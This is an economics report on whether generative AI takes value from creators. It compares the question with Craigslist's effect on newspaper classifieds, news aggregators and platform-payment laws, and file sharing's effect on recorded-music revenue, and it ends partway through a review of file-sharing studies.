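# Does Generative AI Take Value from Creators? A Comparison with Earlier Internet Disruptions to Publishing and the Creative Industries

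## What it means to say that a technology takes value from creators

Generative AI systems produce text, images, music and video on request. Companies build them by training models to predict a large body of existing work, such as books, news articles, photographs and songs. Much of that work is under copyright, and the systems' output can compete with it for readers, listeners and clients. Many writers, artists, musicians and publishers therefore accuse AI companies of taking value from them. Record labels made a similar accusation against file-sharing services around 2000, and newspapers made it against search engines. To judge any of these cases, we need some idea of what counts as taking value, and the accusers mean several different things by it.

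### The charge and the usual reply

In January 2026 the Human Artistry Campaign, which represents a broad group of American creative workers and businesses, launched an advertising campaign under the slogan "Stealing Isn't Innovation". IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech’s Alleged AI Copyright Theft* (2026) describes its core message as a protest against the "illegal mass harvesting of copyrighted works". The fuller text, in Allegro's *“Stealing Isn’t Innovation” campaign launches* (2026), combines three claims that need separate evidence: that technology companies copied creative work without permission or payment, that they use it to make products that compete with the originals, and that if this continues, creators will soon be unable to afford to make anything new. The British Copyright Council and more than 31,000 others signed a one-sentence statement calling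 unlicensed training "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods" of the people behind the works.

The usual reply to the claim that AI takes value from creators is that every new technology costs somebody income. In *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy*, a volume he edited as chief economist of the US Copyright Office, Lutes (2025) notes that photography made portraits cheaper and that streaming cut the cost of physical distribution. He suggests that AI may differ from these precedents only in magnitude. In *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*, the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge objects to the word "stealing" because it thinks the word confuses piracy with model training, but it accepts that the economic risk to creators is real.

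The camera competed with painters, but a photographer did not need their canvases to take a portrait. A language model competes with writers and also could not exist without other people's text. Most of the argument about extraction comes from this combination of competition and dependence.

### Four meanings of "extractive"

Economists who call a business extractive usually mean that it collects rent, which is income above what a competitive market would pay. A firm can collect rent because it owns something scarce or holds power over others. O'Reilly (2024), in *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents*, quotes Mariana Mazzucato and Josh Ryan-Collins, who define rent as the part of a reward that exceeds the recipient's contribution to creating value. He does not treat all rent as abuse. He accepts Joseph Schumpeter's view that innovators earn unusual profits for a while, and he thinks suppliers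 and customers also gain while the market is growing. He sees a problem when growth slows and the company starts to profit at its suppliers' expense. At Amazon, he and his colleagues found that the most-clicked sponsored products cost 17% more and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own sorting criteria. In 2024 he placed AI developers in the early, generous phase and expected the same pressures to reach them later.

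The weak point of this definition is the word "contribution", because nobody knows how much one newspaper adds to a search engine's profits, let alone a chatbot's. Paris and Benghozi (2025), in *Generative AI, online platforms and compensation for content*, argue that individual works on large platforms no longer have a clear, measurable share in the total. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, offer a more workable distinction. A platform that draws readers' attention away from newspapers has a "competitive effect" on them, even if it uses none of their reporting. A platform that attracts those readers with the newspapers' own information also has a "theft effect". Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet separate the two effects partly because they call for different policies.

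Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson distinguish extractive from inclusive institutions, where institutions are the laws and arrangements that shape what people can own and do. According to Acemoglu's *Nobel Lecture* (2025), extractive institutions exist to take resources, rents and labour from the population, often for a narrow elite, while inclusive ones protect the property and opportunities of a broad section of society. One of their leading examples of extractive institutions is colonial Barbados, where planters held their estates securely but the enslaved majority had no rights even to their own labour. Applied to creative work, this suggests that strong copyright is not enough to make a system inclusive. Who benefits also depends on who can enforce their rights, which record labels and AI companies may be able to do when a freelance illustrator cannot afford to.

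Other critics take the comparison with mining literally. Hogan and Lepage-Richer, in *Extractive AI*, list the "plundering" of artists' and writers' work alongside the lithium, cobalt, energy and water that data centres require, including about 700,000 litres of fresh water to train GPT-3. The analogy is exact for water, since a litre that cools a server is not available to a farm, but it fails for a novel, which is still there after a thousand models have trained on it. Economists call creative works non-rival because one person's use leaves them intact for everyone else. But the supply of new novels could run short. Christian Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, bases his analysis for the European Parliament on this distinction between the stock of existing works and the flow of future ones (Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*). Whether the mining comparison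 applies to creative works depends on whether AI reduces that flow, which is an empirical question.

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias give the claim its broadest meaning in their work on "data colonialism". They described it to Anna D’Alton of the LSE Review of Books as an emerging social order in which elites seize human life, in the form of data, as they once seized land and labour. They say the term is not a metaphor, though they do not claim that data colonialism matches historical colonialism exactly. In Truthout's *AI Companies Want to Colonize Our Data. Here’s How We Stop Them*, they apply the idea to generative AI and argue that copyright is too narrow a way to understand the problem, because the companies also want emails, family photographs and everything else that people post. A law article, *Banana republic* (2025), focuses more on the arts and argues that the AI-driven creative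 economy repeats colonial patterns of appropriation. These arguments are about consent and power, so data on earnings, such as musicians' incomes, can do little to prove or refute them.

In the rest of this report, a business or technology is "extractive" if it gains by taking value that others produced and returns less than it takes. It may also deplete the source of that value. Figures can help show whether a business or technology fits this definition.

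### How creative work earns money

A song or an investigation costs a lot to make and almost nothing to copy. Lutes explains that if anyone could sell copies freely, competition would push the price down to the cost of copying, which is effectively zero for a digital file, and the maker might never recover the original expense. Copyright temporarily lets the maker stop others from selling copies, and so charge more.

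Makers use that power in several ways. Novelists and musicians sell copies, while newspapers and streaming services sell subscriptions. Illustrators, composers and copywriters often work on commission for a client who pays an agreed price whether or not the public ever sees the result. Most news organisations have relied on advertising. They attracted readers with news and sold those readers' attention to advertisers, an arrangement that Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call "peculiar, but workable". If readers get the same news somewhere else, a newspaper can therefore lose its income even though just as many people learn what it reported.

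Creators often reach the public through a publisher or record label, which puts up money and handles sales. The company keeps part of the revenue and pays the rest as royalties, a share of each sale or play set by contract. Money paid to "the music industry" therefore may not all reach musicians. Lutes counts both the recording artist and the label as rightsholders but expects them to react differently to AI. The artist may care more about control over the work, while the label may welcome a cheaper way to produce music.

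### Why a fall in income does not settle the matter

Suppose a website copies a photographer's print and sells it for $20 to a customer who would otherwise have bought it from her at that price. This is a transfer of $20 from her to the site, and no one else gains. Suppose instead that a cheap camera lets a family that could never afford a painter have its portrait taken for $20, and that the family would have paid up to $60. The family gains $40 of new value, which economists call consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. The camera may still take customers from the local painter, and he would then record a loss much like the photographer's.

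Consumer surplus does not appear in any company's revenue, and with AI it may be very large. Peukert cites recent estimates that it is about ten times the AI industry's revenue. This is a serious argument against counting only what creators lose. But it does not fully answer their complaint, because the surplus goes to users, while the losses fall on a much smaller group whose work made the product possible.

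Whether a new product takes value from creators depends largely on whether it is a substitute for their work, which lowers demand for the original, or a complement, which raises it. In *The Map is Eating the Territory*, the political scientist Henry Farrell asks who would buy a 50,000-word book after reading a good 500-word summary for little or nothing. Some people would, since a summary can also advertise the book. Peukert reports a study of Google's book-scanning project which found that digital versions could increase sales of the printed books, particularly the less popular ones. Farrell's larger point is that language models have little worth without good human work to draw on, so they are complements to that work even where their output replaces it.

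Measuring a loss also requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the technology. A magazine whose revenue halved after 2022 might have lost a third of it anyway.

People who agree on the size of a loss can still disagree about whether it matters. For Peukert, the economic purpose of copyright is to encourage future work, not to guarantee income from existing work. Lutes adds that it is inefficient to pay creators more than is needed to produce the best level of output. By that standard, which many novelists would call unjust, a technology that halved novelists' incomes without reducing the number or quality of novels would have done no harm that copyright policy needs to repair.

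### Four tests

Economics and law have no agreed test for extraction. The four questions below are a device for comparing cases as unlike as file sharing and chatbots:

1. On what terms did the business use the work: with permission, for payment, or neither?
2. Does the new product replace the work or promote it?
3. How much money returns to the people who made the work?
4. Do people keep making new work?

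The answers to these questions can differ. A pirate site might use a band's songs without permission and pay nothing, but bring so many people to the band's concerts that the band ends up richer. A fully licensed service might replace record sales and return very little to musicians. The questions also need different evidence. Contracts and court files show the terms of use, and accounts show the payments, but only a comparison with an unaffected group can show replacement. The effect on new work takes the longest to judge, and counting titles is not enough if their quality has changed.

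### One article, with a link and with an answer

In an invented example, a local publisher spends $1,000 on an article about a school budget. The article draws 100,000 visits, each worth two cents in advertising, and so earns $2,000. Of those visits, 40,000 are direct and 60,000 come through a link from a search site, which earns $300 from advertisements beside its results. The publisher makes a profit of $1,000, and the search site and the readers gain as well. Without the search site, the article would earn only $800, less than it cost, and the publisher would not commission it.

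Then the site starts using the article to answer the question itself. In this example, it collects the same two cents from advertisers for each reader who stays, and each of those readers saves time worth one cent.

| | No search site, if written anyway | Site links | Site answers, 30,000 stay | Site answers, 54,000 stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the article | 40,000 | 100,000 | 70,000 | 46,000 |
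| Publisher's revenue | $800 | $2,000 | $1,400 | $920 |
| Publisher's result after the $1,000 cost | −$200 | +$1,000 | +$400 | −$80 |
| Search site's revenue | $0 | $300 | $900 | $1,380 |
| Value of readers' time saved | – | – | $300 | $540 |

When half of the searchers stay on the search site, $600 passes from the publisher to the site, and readers gain $300 of new value. The publisher still makes a profit and will commission the next article. Whether it has suffered a loss depends on the comparison, so both sides can cite a true figure. The publisher is $600 worse off than when the site only provided links, but $400 better off than it would be with no search site, in which case it would not have commissioned the article.

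The article stops being worth writing when visits fall below 50,000, as they do in the last column, even though readers and the search site together still gain far more than the $80 that the publisher loses. The existing article stays online because the publisher has already spent the money, but the publisher doesn't produce the next one, so the site has no new article to summarise. An article that initially earned $1,100 would stop being worth writing after visits fell by only about a tenth.

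A payment of just over $80 would keep the articles coming, while full compensation would cost $1,080. Much of the argument over what AI companies owe concerns amounts between those two figures. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet suggest a reason the site would not pay even the smaller sum, though paying it would seem to be in its own interest. In their account, a single dominant AI firm would have reason to limit what it takes, knowing that taking too much would end the supply of news, but competing firms might not, and the supply could collapse.

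The example simplifies the bargain between publishers and search engines. *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (Brookings, 2026) recounts how publishers let search engines index their pages for free and received visits in return. It uses a small-town reporter's story about the school board to illustrate how AI breaks that bargain. Paris and Benghozi argue that Google adds value to an article when it sends readers to it and extracts value when it keeps them on its own pages.

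Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet generalise the mechanism. In the simplest version of their model, with no misinformation, the flow of new reporting is

((1 − λ) × v / c)^(1/(ε − σ))

where λ is the share of searching time that people spend with intermediaries instead of on producers' own sites, v is the value of new information to readers, and c sets the level of its cost. The exponent depends on how steeply costs rise with output (ε) and how readily readers give more time to more news (σ). With the values the economists use for their diagrams, the exponent is 1. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.4 then cuts the flow of reporting by a quarter at any given stock of information. Those numbers are illustrations and not measurements.

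A higher λ always leaves society worse off in this model. AI also makes existing information easier to find and use, which could offset the damage. People might then use a larger share of a shrinking supply of information, and the model does not determine whether they would end up knowing more or less. The economists identify one factor that slows the decline. AI answers contain errors, so careful users still visit the source to check, though they have less reason to do so as the answers become more reliable.

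## How newspapers lost classified advertising and came to depend on search engines, 1995 to 2023

### The newspaper bundle

For one price, American newspapers in the 1990s gave readers local politics, foreign news, sport, film listings and several pages of classified advertisements, short notices offering jobs, flats and used cars. Few readers wanted the whole bundle. Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2021), in *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, report surveys from 1999 to 2001 in which 63% of respondents said they read the general news, 38% the sports pages and 34% the classifieds.

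US newspapers earned most of their money from advertising, which brought in $49 billion in 2000, against $11 billion from circulation. Classifieds made up 40% of the advertising money, or about $20 billion, roughly a third of the combined total. *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization* (Butts, 2025) puts the average share at 30%. Classifieds were profitable because a three-line notice cost almost nothing to print, and in a town with one daily paper, a person selling a car had few other ways to reach buyers.

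A city hall reporter drew a weekly salary but might write nothing that sold an extra copy. Djourelova and colleagues argue that papers with a local monopoly made large profits from advertising, and that journalists steered part of this money into political reporting, which journalists valued more than readers or advertisers did. Economists call such profits rent. People who advertised flats and used cars in effect paid for school board coverage, whether or not they read it.

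### What Craigslist did to newspapers

Craig Newmark started Craigslist in San Francisco in 1995 as an email list for friends. It became a website the next year and stayed in the Bay Area until 2000. It then expanded to other cities, reaching 115 locations by 2005 and 331 by 2008. Posting was free, except for job ads in some big cities and apartments listed by brokers in New York.

Craigslist's slow spread helps economists separate its effect on newspapers from that of the rest of the internet, which was drawing away readers and advertisers at the same time. They can compare the change at papers in counties that had Craigslist with the change over the same period at papers in counties that did not have it yet. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

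Seamans and Zhu (2010), in *Technology Shocks in Multi-Sided Markets*, added a second comparison, between newspapers with a classified-advertising editor and newspapers without one. Those with an editor probably relied on classifieds. eBay and the job site Monster also took classified advertising from newspapers, but they served the whole country from the start, so controls for each year can account for much of their effect. Djourelova and her colleagues later used a similar design with more complete data, covering over 1,500 daily newspapers from 1995 to 2010. The table gives both sets of estimates for the newspapers that relied on classifieds.

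| | Final estimates by Seamans and Zhu | Djourelova and colleagues, 2021 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a classified advertisement | −20.7% | – |
| Price of a display advertisement | −3.1% | – |
| Subscription price | +3.3% | no significant change |
| Circulation | −4.4% | about −4% |
| Staff positions | – | −14% |

The final estimates by Seamans and Zhu come from a summary that Seamans, in *New Research Looks at Craigslist’s Damaging Blow to Local Newspapers*, gave to his university. The odd one is the subscription price, since a new competitor normally pushes prices down. Seamans and Zhu explain it with a small model. A newspaper sells subscriptions cheaply because each extra reader makes its advertising space more valuable. If the keenest reader would pay 1 for the paper, and each advertiser gains somewhere between 0 and 1 from every reader who sees its notice, the most profitable subscription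 price is

p = (4 − m − n) / 8

where m is the number of potential classified advertisers and n the number of potential display advertisers (the businesses that buy larger advertisements beside the articles). With m and n both at 1, the price is 0.25 and three quarters of potential readers subscribe. If every classified advertiser leaves, m drops to 0, the price rises to 0.375 and only five eighths subscribe. The paper has then lost a sixth of its readers. It must also cut its display rates by a sixth, because advertisers pay for readers. So the damage spreads to parts of the business that Craigslist never entered. The numbers in this example are only illustrative, and the measured effects were much smaller. Djourelova and her colleagues, moreover, found no clear rise in subscription prices at all, so the model may describe the wrong route to a real loss of readers.

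In the published version of *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, Seamans and Zhu estimate that Craigslist saved buyers of classified advertisements $5.0 billion between 2000 and 2007, in year-2000 dollars. This figure is better read as money that stayed with people selling cars and letting flats than as the sum that Craigslist took from newspapers, which is how people often quote it. Craigslist itself kept very little. The study's 2010 draft cites a business site's estimate that the company earned about $150 million in 2009 and could have earned at least $1 billion had it tried. Craigslist also created new value, because many of its users posted notices that they would never have paid a newspaper to print.

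The $5 billion that the study attributes to Craigslist is small beside the industry's losses. Over eight years it comes to about $625 million a year, or some 3% of what classifieds earned in 2000. Newspapers' annual advertising revenue fell by $23 billion between 2000 and 2010. The journalist Mathew Ingram is right that Craigslist alone cannot account for most of this decline. He also called the company a scapegoat and complained that the study treated it as though no other website had disrupted newspapers. That criticism of the method is wrong, because the study was designed to separate Craigslist's effect from that of everything else online.

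### From lost advertisements to lost reporting

The later study, by Djourelova and colleagues, examines how Craigslist hurt newsrooms. If Craigslist had chosen places where newspapers were already weak, the comparison would have been biased, so the economists checked for this first. Craigslist entered populous counties with good internet access earlier, but after they controlled for population and internet access, the timing was unrelated to the local paper's circulation or staffing. About 45% of the newspapers never faced a local Craigslist during the period, and they served as the main control group.

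Craigslist led newspapers to cut staff but did not reduce the number of newspapers. After it arrived, the average paper cut 1.2 of the roughly 21 positions it listed in an industry yearbook, or about 6%, and nearly all of the cuts came at papers that had relied on classifieds. Those papers printed as many pages as before with fewer staff. They lost editors who covered politics, while the number of sports and entertainment editors did not clearly change.

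Coverage fell along with staffing. In the 2021 draft, newspapers that relied on classifieds reduced their mentions of local congressional candidates and representatives by about 30% relative to other newspapers. The final figure seems to be much lower. Butts, describing the published study, reports an average fall of 12% in mentions of candidates in local congressional races. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but the 12% is safer to quote, and the draft's other effect sizes also warrant some caution.

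The readers who left after Craigslist's expansion were mostly people likely to read the general news, rather than those who came for the classifieds. Djourelova and her colleagues found this by using surveys from before the expansion to predict which kinds of people read which sections, then looking at who stopped reading. This suggests that readers left because the paper had got worse. They did not turn to national papers, television, radio or news websites in any measurable way, so they probably ended up knowing less about local politics.

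Voting also changed, though turnout did not clearly fall. In the areas where papers had depended most on classifieds, the draft shows a 13% drop in split-ticket voting, in which people vote for one party's candidate for president and another's for Congress. Ideologically extreme candidates also did better. The published version (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2025, *Review of Economic Studies*) keeps both findings. The likely reason is that voters who know little about a local candidate rely on the party label.

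Craigslist therefore harmed reporting, but it was not extractive. It published no news and copied no articles, and newspaper journalism contributed nothing to its product. In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's terms, it had a competitive effect but no theft effect. People selling used cars had helped fund coverage of Congress by buying newspaper ads, and they stopped once they could advertise more cheaply elsewhere. Because ordinary competition can reduce the amount of new work, a decline in new work is not enough to show extraction in any of the later cases.

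### Content in exchange for visits

Search engines and social networks were more closely tied to journalism because they displayed it. Google News, which opened in 2002 and employs no reporters, uses software to gather stories from other sites, group them by subject and show a headline, a sentence or two and a link for each. Publishers could keep Google's crawler, the program that collects their pages, off their sites, but very few did because the links brought visitors. In December 2009 Google said that Google News alone was sending a billion clicks a month to 25,000 publishers.

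Facebook made a similar exchange, except that publishers and readers posted the links. By 2015 the analytics firm Parse.ly was recording more visits to its client news sites from Facebook than from Google. Money did not normally change hands in either exchange, and the platforms could change the terms without notice. When Facebook decided in January 2018 to favour posts from friends and family, publishers who had hired staff to write for its feed had no contract to enforce.

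Both companies also sold advertising, so they competed with newspapers for the same budgets. The dispute over links is about whether the headlines and extracts kept readers away from newspapers' own sites or brought them there. An aggregator, a site that collects other publishers' stories, can do both. One reader may skim headlines on Google News instead of visiting a newspaper's home page, while another may click through to a paper she would not otherwise have read. The aggregator is a substitute for newspapers' sites if it reduces visits to them overall, and a complement if it increases them. Two accidents allowed economists to measure this net effect.

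### What happened when the links disappeared

In the first, Google had a licence to host stories on its own pages from the Associated Press, a news agency that American newspapers and broadcasters own jointly. While the two sides negotiated a renewal, Google stopped adding the stories from 23 December 2009 until some time in February 2010. Yahoo News carried them throughout. Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Content Aggregation by Platforms*, compared where the users of each aggregator went next.

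After the agency's stories disappeared from Google News, 28% fewer Google News users went on to a news site, relative to Yahoo's users. Chiou and Tucker calculate that this amounted to roughly 110 million lost visits a month. The drop was in visits to local sites and to national sites with a reputation for quality. If people had been reading the agency's stories on Google instead of visiting newspapers, visits should have risen. Readers apparently used the agency's short version as an introduction and then looked for a paper that had more.

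The result is striking because Google was showing more than a snippet. But Chiou and Tucker studied only people who had already arrived at an aggregator, and did not measure how many would have gone straight to a newspaper's home page if Google News had not existed.

A new Spanish copyright law, due to take effect in January 2015, required aggregators to pay for showing extracts and did not let publishers waive the fee. Google closed Google News in Spain on 16 December 2014, and the Yahoo and Bing aggregators followed. *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (Calzada and Gil, 2016) compared visits to Spanish news outlets with visits elsewhere in Europe, where Google News stayed open. Daily visits to the Spanish outlets fell by 8% to 14%, according to the published version. Outlets with little traffic lost the most, and advertising revenue appears to have fallen too.

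*The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption* (Athey, Mobius and Pal, 2021) used browsing records that users of Microsoft products in Spain had agreed to share. It paired 2,317 people who had used Google News with 2,317 who had not but who read the same amount and kinds of news after Google News closed in Spain. Since each pair read alike without Google News, it probably caused any difference in their reading before the closure. In that earlier period, the Google News users read about 20% more news in total, including Google's own pages, and viewed about 10% more pages on publishers' sites.

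That 10% is much less than the 24% of these users' news reading that Google News accounted for before the closure. Afterwards, they replaced part of that reading by searching or going directly to a newspaper. A platform that counts every click it sends as a benefit to the publisher overstates its contribution, since some of those readers would have come anyway.

I would expect a larger gap between the two Spanish studies' findings. They appear to agree almost exactly, and Athey and colleagues present them that way.

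The 10% drop applies to people who used Google News, while Calzada and Gil's 8% to 14% applies to all visits, including those by people who never used it. A drop confined to Google News users should be a smaller percentage of all visits. The closure of the other aggregators may partly explain why it was not clearly smaller. Both studies found a drop, but the size of the total effect is less certain than the similar percentages make it seem.

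The gains were also uneven across publishers. Google News raised page views at outlets below the top 20 by about 26%. At the top 20, it had no significant effect on total page views, but article views were about 20% higher and home page views about 14% lower. Home pages earned a large share of advertising revenue, so a big newspaper could have kept its visits and still lost money. It also lost some control over which story readers saw first. The larger Spanish newspapers had been the main supporters of the law, and the closure of Google News at least improved their position against smaller rivals.

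That was good for journalism if the small outlets did their own reporting, because Google News was helping to pay for it. But if they mostly rewrote stories from the big papers, Google News was sending readers to the copies. Athey and her colleagues could not tell which was more common.

### Attempts to make platforms pay

Germany introduced a similar law before Spain did. The German law, which was aimed at Google and took effect in August 2013, gave publishers the right to charge aggregators for extracts, but unlike the Spanish law it let them grant a free licence. In October 2014 Google stopped showing extracts from publishers that had not given permission. Axel Springer, one of the largest, refused at first and lost 8% of its visits, according to *What Do News Aggregators Do?*. It gave permission within weeks. The publishers' association then let Google use the extracts free of charge,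 while Google's smaller German competitors, which got no such licence, cut back or closed.

The EU's highest court ruled the German law unenforceable in 2019 because the government had not notified the European Commission of it. By then an EU directive had created a similar right across the Union, with exceptions for links and very short extracts. Spain's version let publishers negotiate individually, and Google News reopened there in June 2022. Publishers have received modest sums. Corint Media, which represents many German publishers, asked Google for €420 million for 2022. In 2023 it accepted an interim €3.2 million a year while arbitration continued.

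Australia tried to make platforms pay publishers through bargaining rules rather than copyright. Its News Media Bargaining Code of 2021 allowed the government to designate a platform, which would then have to negotiate with publishers. If talks failed, each side would submit a final offer and an arbitrator would pick one of the two. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week in February 2021, until the government amended the bill. Google and Facebook then signed private deals to avoid designation, and the government never designated any platform. Rod Sims, who had led the competition authority that designed the code, estimated that the deals were worth more than A$200 million a year.

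The deals ran out, however, and in March 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would not renew its own, worth an estimated A$70 million a year. The code was a weak remedy because Meta could avoid it by removing news altogether. Parliament closed that loophole on 20 August 2026. Stan (2026) explains in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* that the four companies now owe a levy of 2.5% of their local advertising revenue, whether or not they carry news, unless they strike deals with eight news businesses.

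Money that platforms spend on deals with publishers counts against the levy, and the formula for distributing the proceeds favours regional and smaller publishers, according to AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (2026). The government had planned to cap any one outlet's share of a platform's payment at 17%, but restored a 25% cap after Nine and News Corp objected, as AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026) reports. The law does not cover AI platforms. The White House called an earlier draft of it "foreign extortion", according to Gray's *The News Bargaining Incentive is put on ice* (2026).

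Canada passed its Online News Act, modelled on the Australian code, in June 2023. Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada that August. Google threatened to remove news from its Canadian search results, then agreed in November to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, into a fund for news organisations. The government's draft rules had implied payments of about C$172 million from Google and C$60 million from Meta. In October 2024 the Canadian regulator exempted Google from the bargaining process for five years in return for the payment.

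Canadian publishers thus received money from Google but lost the readers who had reached them through Facebook. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that after a year their total engagement on social media had fallen by 43%, because other networks had not made up for the loss of Facebook and Instagram. Small local outlets with no other way to reach an audience had the most to lose. Meta seems to have lost little. Reuters reported in August 2023 that outside tracking firms saw no drop in Canadians' use of Facebook.

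### What the platforms owe

The largest estimates of what Google and Meta owe publishers far exceed any of these payments. In 2023 the economists Patrick Holder, Haaris Mateen and Haris Tabakovic and the journalism scholar Anya Schiffrin calculated that the two companies should pay US publishers between $11.9 billion and $13.9 billion a year. That is more than the $9.8 billion that the Pew Research Center estimated all US newspapers earned from advertising in 2022. The four researchers estimated how much of each company's advertising revenue depended on news and assigned half of that amount to the publishers.

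Opponents reply that a link is already a payment. In the invented example of the school-budget article, links brought the publisher $1,000 and the search site $300. If they had agreed to split the total equally, each would have had $650, and the publisher would have owed the site $350. With other figures, the site could owe the publisher. A famous newspaper gains little from a link if its readers would have come to its home page anyway, and it may lose by it, as the large Spanish papers perhaps did.

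A publisher's bargaining power also depends on whether it negotiates alone. Google could do without Axel Springer because other German papers covered the same events, but it might not have been able to do without all of them. A single publisher can add almost nothing to a platform even when the press as a whole adds a lot. This is the best argument for letting publishers bargain together, and it explains why individual deals may pay less than journalism is worth to a platform.

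Some evidence on the value of the whole press comes from Google, which reported a test in March 2025 that removed European news publishers from the search results of 1% of users in eight countries. Google said that use of its services fell by 0.8% and that advertising revenue did not measurably change. It had an obvious interest in this result, and a temporary test on a few users cannot show what would happen if everyone learned that Google had no news. Still, the result fits what happened to Facebook in Canada, and it makes a debt of $10 billion or more hard to defend as the price platforms would pay to keep the links. Governments may have good reasons to tax large platforms and spend the money on reporting, because reporting benefits readers and voters in ways that advertisers do not pay for. Australia's new levy, which applies even to a platform with no news, is closer to such a tax than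 to a fee for using anyone's work.

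## File sharing and the fall of recorded music revenue, 1999 to 2014

Napster, a program that the American college student Shawn Fanning launched in 1999, let users download whole songs for free, whereas Google News showed only a sentence or two of an article and a link to the rest. Over the next 15 years, the record industry's revenue roughly halved. Economists spent most of that time debating whether file sharing had caused the decline, and only later asked whether musicians were making less new music as a result.

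### How Napster worked and how it ended

Napster's users copied songs from CDs to their computers as MP3s, a compressed format that reduced an album from about 700 megabytes to 50. A central server listed the files on every logged-on user's computer. Users searched the list for a song, chose someone who had it and copied it directly from that person's hard drive. Napster itself stored no music. In *File-Sharing*, the economist Stan Liebowitz (2005) suggests that "file-copying" would be a more accurate name, since nobody lends anything or gets it back. The copyright owners neither gave permission nor received any money.

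Record companies sued Napster, and in February 2001 a federal appeals court ruled in *A&M Records v. Napster* that its users were probably infringing copyright and that Napster was probably liable for helping them. An injunction then effectively closed the service. Napster was easy to close because it depended on a central server, which many of its successors, such as Kazaa, did not. Liebowitz cites estimates that users copied 2.79 billion files in Napster's busiest month, February 2001, and that by August four replacements were carrying 3.05 billion a month. That was about as many songs as the industry sold worldwide, though he warns that such counts rarely agree. The record companies later sued thousands of individual users.

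At first an MP3 was a poor substitute for a CD, because most people could play it only on a computer. By June 2002 just over half of American file sharers had a drive that could write songs to a blank CD, and portable players such as the iPod soon made copying to CD unnecessary.

### How far revenue fell

The published figures for the fall in revenue look contradictory. *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products* (Waldfogel, 2015) reports that revenue fell by about a third in the dozen years after Napster. *How much of the decline in sound recording sales is due to file-sharing?* (Liebowitz, 2014) puts the fall in the United States at 70% by 2013.

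Most of the gap comes from inflation and the choice of years. By the industry's own count, worldwide revenue fell from $26.6 billion in 1999 to $14.97 billion in 2014 (Nicholson, 2015, *Global Music Business Revenues Fall Below $15 Billion, According to IFPI Report*). US sales at retail prices fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 (The Week, *The U.S. music industry made more money from online streaming*) to $6.97 billion in 2014 (*2014 music business flat as streaming offset CD sales drop*, 2015). Liebowitz's 70% figure is adjusted for inflation, but these totals are not.

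| | Period | Before inflation | After inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1999–2014 | −44% | – |
| United States | 1999–2014 | −52% | – |
| United States, Liebowitz | 1999–2013 | – | −70% |
| Rest of the world, Liebowitz | 1999–2013 | −46% | −62% |

*Music Piracy and its Effects on Demand, Supply, and Welfare* (Waldfogel, 2011) reports that worldwide sales of CDs and other physical recordings fell from $37 billion in 1999 to $25 billion in 2007, which fits Waldfogel's figure of "about a third". He also applies that figure to total US revenue up to 2008, but it looks too low there. Liebowitz puts the fall in that total at 59% after adjusting for inflation, and it would still be nearly half without the adjustment.

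Another mistake is to mix retail and wholesale figures. US recorded music revenue in 2014 was $6.97 billion at retail value but $4.86 billion wholesale. Comparing the wholesale figure with the 1999 retail total gives a fall of two thirds, even without adjusting for inflation. Revenue recovered later, with paid streaming.

### Did file sharing cause the fall?

In theory, file sharing could have reduced music sales or increased them. Some people downloaded albums they would not have bought. In a survey of American college students published in 2006, Rafael Rob and Joel Waldfogel found that the students valued the albums they had bought at $15.91 on average and the ones they had downloaded at $10.66, which was less than a CD usually cost. Other listeners bought an album because they had heard it free.

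Keen listeners both download and buy more music, so comparing the purchases of heavy and light downloaders can make file sharing look harmless even when it is not. Economists therefore look for an "instrument", something that changes how much people download but has no other connection with how much they buy.

*The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales* (Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf, 2007) used German school holidays to estimate how file sharing affected US album sales. German pupils on holiday had more time online and made more files available, so Americans could download songs faster, and there was no other obvious way for the holidays to affect American record sales. The study compared logs of 1.75 million downloads from two servers over 17 weeks in late 2002 with weekly US sales of 680 albums. The estimated effect on sales was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even on the least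 precise estimates, the loss was at most 3% of sales, less than a third of that year's decline.

In *Why the Oberholzer-Gee/Strumpf Article on File Sharing Is Not Credible*, Liebowitz (2016) disputed almost every part of this. He calculated that holidays affected less than 0.2% of the files available to Americans, too little to have a measurable effect. He also noticed that, according to the published numbers, 79% of German pupils were on holiday in an average week, about four times the true share. In *The effect of file sharing on record sales, revisited*, Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2016) replied that he had left out many older and younger pupils who shared files, and that their result held even without the December data, but they did not explain the 79% figure. In *Responding to Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's Attempted Defense of Their Piracy Paper*, Liebowitz (2017) reported that their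 holiday and download figures were misaligned by a week. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf had never released the full data that might settle the matter, and without it their near-zero result deserves little weight.

American households without a computer spent 43% less on CDs in 2004 than in 1999, though they could hardly have been downloading music. This suggests that file sharing was not the only reason CD spending fell. But part of the drop may reflect a change in which households had no computer. Better-off households were buying computers during those years, so the households still without one in 2004 were probably poorer than those without one in 1999.

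Most other studies found that downloads displaced sales. Students in Rob and Waldfogel's study bought about one album fewer for every five they downloaded. A simple comparison in Alejandro Zentner's survey data from seven European countries suggested that file sharers bought more music. But when he used people's computer skills as an instrumental variable, he estimated that file sharing reduced the probability of buying a CD by 30%. Liebowitz (2005) compared sales in 99 American cities before and after file sharing began, using internet use as a proxy for downloading, and attributed the entire decline in sales to file sharing.

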